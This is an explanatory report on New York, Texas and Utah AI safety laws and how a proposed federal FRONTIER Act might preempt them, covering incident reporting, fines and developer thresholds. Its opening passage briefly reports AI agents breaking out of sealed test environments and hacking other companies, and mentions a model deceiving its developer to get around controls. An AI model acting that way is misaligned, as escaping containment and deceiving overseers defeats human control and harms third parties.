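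All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several recent cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody is hurt, a company would usually have to report such a breakout only if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for theft or loss of control, so it would lead to many more reports.

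The public will not see these reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 it must give state leaders an annual report with anonymized totals. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests sending the reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

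### Enforcement

The oversight office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director. He was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She had chosen Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her Economic Justice Division, to lead it and was still hiring staff.

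DIGIT can write rules to carry out the law and may consider adding requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad power.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, found that the act also sets no fine for smaller developers that violate its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general might be able to use Executive Law section 63(12), an older New York statute against repeated illegality in business, though a single missed report would be unlikely to qualify. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

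Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Illinois law's main addition is an annual outside audit starting in 2028, which is close to what Bores first proposed for New York.

### Would the FRONTIER Act displace it?

The president's executive order and the March framework do not displace the RAISE Act, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the act could be a prime target for a lawsuit under the order. The FRONTIER Act would be binding if enacted. On the second of the five questions, section 9 protects developers, the only companies the RAISE Act binds.

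Most of the New York duties also concern subjects that section 9 covers. Publishing a framework and summarizing risk assessments are disclosures about catastrophic risk, and the 72-hour rule is incident reporting. Registration seems to be covered too, because the U.S. House text on auditing mentions any requirement to obtain "registration" as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

New York could argue that two of the act's duties would survive section 9. One requires a company to follow its safety practices, whereas section 9 covers their disclosure. The other requires a list of supported languages, which has little to do with catastrophe. The ban on releasing dangerous models, which Hochul removed, would probably have been safer from section 9 than anything she kept, because it was not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports.

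The savings clauses give the RAISE Act little protection. The act is not a generally applicable law, because it targets AI developers, and it does not specifically protect minors or govern the state's own use of AI. Whether it is preempted therefore depends on timing, the fifth question.

### Is a law from 2025 "new"?

If the "new" obligations in section 9 are only those that states create after the federal act, the RAISE Act survives, because Hochul signed it before the bill existed. The drafting history supports this reading. The sponsors' June draft plainly covered existing laws, and DLA Piper concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws. In July the sponsors dropped the words "continue in effect" and added "new," which a court would be reluctant to treat as meaningless.

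If "new" means additional to the federal obligations, the date of the state law does not matter. Section 9 fits this reading because it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and a ban on enforcement is most useful against laws that already exist. The bill's purpose fits too. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan promised companies "a single, clear national standard," which they would not have if New York, California and Illinois kept the laws that the sponsors' summary names as targets. New York also could not count on a presumption in favor of state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply one to an express preemption clause.

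The second reading still seems likelier, but Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new" or by adding a date.

Under the first reading, New York keeps its statute but probably cannot add to it, because any reporting duty that DIGIT created after the federal act would be new. Under the second, New York might still keep duties that merely repeat federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed states to enforce duties identical to federal requirements, even though the federal statute barred "different" or additional ones. A company would reply that having to send the same report to a second government office is an additional requirement.

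### Two companies under both sets of thresholds

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. New York's definition is based only on revenue in the last calendar year.

Suppose a startup and a software company have each trained a frontier model. The startup earned $300 million last year and spent $2 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, while the software company earned $600 million and spent $400 million over the same periods. New York's law would classify only the software company as large, and the federal bill would classify only the startup as large.

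| Duty | Startup, New York | Startup, federal bill | Software company, New York | Software company, federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Register with the government | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
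| Report incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | None set for these duties | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

If the FRONTIER Act displaced New York's law, the startup would have four new duties and would not be relieved of any significant ones. The software company would no longer have to publish a framework, register or send quarterly summaries, and no federal duties would replace these. It would also no longer need the audit required by Illinois, if that state's law covers it. But it could face much larger fines for a late incident report, because the federal penalty applies to every frontier developer and grows daily. If existing state laws survived, both companies would have to follow state and federal rules.

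The federal test is better at catching companies like the startup. Bores and Gounardes had wanted to measure computing costs because an AI developer can raise billions from investors while earning very little. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company is building, especially when it includes sales by affiliates that have nothing to do with AI. But the software company has also trained a frontier model, and it faces lighter requirements under a test based on spending.

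A federal floor would close that gap. The startup would have all the federal duties, and the software company would keep its New York duties on the framework, registration and quarterly summaries because they are stricter than the federal rules for a company of its kind. The broader federal definition of an incident would apply to both, and the Illinois audit would remain. Congress would have to write the floor so that courts compared the laws duty by duty and company by company, because New York's law is weaker than the federal bill for the startup and stricter for the software company.

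The main objection to a federal floor is that companies would still have to deal with more than one regulator. New York has already reduced that burden for incident reports. DIGIT may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a company that follows the federal rule then satisfies New York's by sending DIGIT a copy of each report. No such federal rule existed when Davis Polk reviewed the law. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, which defines an incident more broadly, would probably qualify.

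## Texas and Utah: banned purposes and disclosure to consumers

Texas and Utah have Republican governors and legislatures, and both regulate AI more lightly than Colorado, Illinois or New York. Texas bans a short list of harmful purposes and mostly lets companies decide how to build and test their products. Utah requires businesses to disclose, when a customer asks, that the customer is talking to a machine. The FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of this in place, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked most of it.

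### What Texas dropped from its first draft

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in December 2024 as HB 1709. Much of the bill resembled Colorado's 2024 law, including a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, yearly impact assessments and a right to appeal. The duty of care would have covered distributors too, and deployers would have had to tell people which factors a system used in decisions about them. The draft would also have banned any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material, which could have covered many ordinary image generators.

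Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) links the retreat from this draft to President Trump's January 2025 order against burdensome AI rules. Driscoll's *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (2026) also credits industry pushback. Capriglione filed a much shorter bill, HB 149, in March 2025. It dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments, the right to appeal and most of the notices. It also dropped the exemption for small businesses, so the final law covers companies of any size. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0.

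### The Texas bans

HB 149 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under the current text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may:

- develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime;
- develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class;
- develop or deploy one with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights;
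- develop or distribute one with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes;
- intentionally develop or distribute a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

"Sole intent" is very hard to prove. A company that sells an image generator for profit does not violate the ban that requires it, even if the company knows that some customers make illegal deepfakes, because profit is another purpose. The bans on manipulation and discrimination do not include the word "sole," so a company with mixed motives can violate them.

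Government bodies have extra duties. They must disclose to people that they are interacting with AI, even if it is obvious. They may not assign social scores that lead to treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the scored behavior. Without consent, they also may not use AI to identify people from biometric data, or gather their images from the internet for that purpose, if doing so would infringe their rights. Health care providers are the main private businesses with a duty to disclose, and they must tell patients about AI used in their treatment by the day the treatment begins, except in emergencies.

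HB 149 also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI. This makes the rules uniform across Texas, as companies want Congress to do for the whole country.

### How Texas enforces them

Only the attorney general can sue. A single consumer complaint is enough to open an investigation, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas just created a new model for state AI regulation* points out. The attorney general can then demand descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and safeguards, along with any performance metrics and known limitations.

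Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies avoids the suit. Otherwise the penalties are:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A company is not liable if somebody else misuses its system, or if it discovers its own violation through feedback or testing. Davis Polk also lists substantial compliance with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework as a defense, but the statute ties that defense to a violation the company discovers through internal review. A company that follows the framework but first learns of a violation from the attorney general's letter may not be protected. Testing is an odd defense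 for a law about intent, since tests show a system's behavior rather than its makers' intentions.

Texas also created a program that lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses. The state can extend a test for good cause but cannot waive the bans.

According to Driscoll, by early June 2026 nobody had sued under the act, the state had collected no penalties, and the testing program had announced no participants. Attorney General Ken Paxton has relied on older consumer law instead. On October 23 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of deceiving Texans about ChatGPT's safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists one count under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a children's online safety law, but none under HB 149.

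Paxton had good reason to choose the older law, which has a lower threshold of proof than HB 149 and no 60-day cure period. He is asking the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to block new OpenAI models in Texas until a court-approved evaluator clears them. That would be stricter than anything in New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI told Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

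### A hiring tool that rejects more women

Suppose a company uses the same résumé-screening tool in Houston and Chicago. In each city, 400 men and 400 women apply to be warehouse supervisors, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. It learned from past hiring records to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which more of the women have because they took time off to raise children. Nobody at the company or the vendor wanted to reject women.

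In Chicago, the company may have violated Illinois HB 3773, which does not require intent. A rejected woman can file a charge with the state. The company would probably try to show that employment gaps predict job performance, and would likely lose if it could not.

In Houston, the same numbers would not be enough to show a violation of HB 149, which requires intent and provides that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove it. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as an email from a manager who kept the tool because it favored men. Knowing about the gap and doing nothing might not prove intent either. Texas courts could borrow the test from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, in which the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely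 in spite of it.

Driscoll sees a conflict between the sentence on disparate impact and the instruction that courts construe the act broadly. The conflict looks small because courts usually give a specific provision priority over a general statement of purpose.

The rejected woman in Houston may not even be able to start an investigation, because the complaint system is for a "consumer," and the act's definition of that term excludes people acting in an employment context. But she would lose almost nothing if Congress displaced HB 149, since she could still sue under federal employment law or the Texas Labor Code, both of which allow disparate impact claims.

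### Utah's disclosure law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, SB 149, took effect on May 1, 2024. It originally required disclosure of AI on request in business activities generally, including dealings with other businesses and employees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Licensed professionals had to disclose AI without being asked whenever a client interacted with it. SB 226 narrowed both duties in May 2025.

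A business must now disclose its use of generative AI only when a customer asks during a consumer transaction. The Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a "clear and unambiguous request." Asking a phone company's chatbot whether it is human meets that standard, but typing "is anybody even listening?" probably does not.

Licensed professionals must still disclose their use of AI without being asked, but only in "high-risk" interactions. These involve health, financial or biometric data, or personalized advice in areas such as finance, law or health care, according to the National Law Review. A therapist whose chatbot asks new patients about their symptoms must tell them they are using AI before the chat starts. A chatbot that only books appointments would probably not require disclosure.

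Under Utah's safe harbor, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Safe harbor* (2026), the state cannot act against a business for failing to disclose if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The 2024 act also prevents a business from escaping consumer protection law by blaming its AI for a false statement.

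The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "Learning Lab" where companies can test risky uses of AI under state supervision. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes the lab as a way to try products without immediately facing the usual fines. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but SB 332 extended it to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

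### The White House and HB 286

In 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. A House committee backed the bill 8 to 0 in January.

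On February 12, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo that calls the bill "unfixable" and says the White House is "categorically opposed" to it. The memo gives no legal argument. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials had pressed Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill without proposing changes that would make it acceptable.

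House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House filed it with its failed bills on March 6. A separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate.

Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) contrasts the memo with the carve-out for child safety in Executive Order 14365. That carve-out limits only the advisers' proposals to Congress, so the memo did not breach it. But HB 286 shows that the White House can help stop a state law without preempting it.

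### Republican officials disagree about preemption

Utah Governor Spencer Cox has argued that protecting children from AI is the states' job (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). Other Republican leaders in the state oppose regulating how companies develop AI because they fear developers would leave the country for places with laxer laws. Fiefia said his bill did not regulate development, since it only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents.

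House Speaker Mike Schultz was more sympathetic to the White House, saying he understood its concern about states legislating on matters such as national security. That concern is reasonable for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, because federal agencies have classified information that Utah lacks. It is a weaker objection to the bill's child-protection plans, which lawmakers could have kept while removing the rest.

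Texas Governor Greg Abbott was more cautious when he signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, nine days before the U.S. Senate struck the moratorium. In a message attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would eventually be. If federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised."

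Abbott argued only that Texas should not lose money by resisting, not that Congress should preempt its law. His instruction would have a limited effect on HB 149 because Texans elect their attorney general separately and the governor does not control the office's lawsuits. The instruction applies only if a federal statute prohibits enforcement, and no federal statute does.

### The five questions applied to Texas and Utah

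The executive order doesn't displace the Texas or Utah law. Driscoll thinks the Texas act gives the Justice Department's task force little to challenge, because the act doesn't require bias testing or make companies change truthful outputs.

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked most duties on developers and deployers, including Utah's disclosure rules. Its exemption for laws with criminal penalties would not have covered the Texas ban on AI built to produce child sexual abuse material, because HB 149 has only civil penalties. Prosecutors could still have used the Texas Penal Code. Both states' testing programs would probably have survived, because they make it easier to deploy AI.

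Of the two states' rules, section 121 of the June 2026 draft could displace only Texas's duties on developers. A developer who builds a system with the intent to discriminate does so before deployment, and could argue that section 121 bars Texas from punishing that act. Texas could reply that section 121 covers AI "models," while HB 149 covers "systems," the products built around them, and that the state cannot collect a penalty until somebody deploys the system. That reply is stronger against a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model than against one that trains its own. Texas could still enforce its bans against deployers, and Utah's disclosure rules would stand because they concern use.

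Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would barely affect the Texas and Utah laws, because neither requires catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. A frontier developer under investigation in Texas might refuse to hand over the results of its catastrophic-risk tests, arguing that section 9 covers their disclosure. Texas could answer that its power to demand the results is not "new," because it predates the federal bill.

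Both federal bills would also leave in place the deceptive practices law Paxton sued under, because that law applies to every business. If the court ordered an outside evaluation of new models, OpenAI could argue that the order was a state audit requirement. Texas would have the stronger argument if the order rested only on the general ban on deception.

Utah's disclosure law could disappear before Congress displaces it. Unless the legislature extends it again, it will expire in July 2027.
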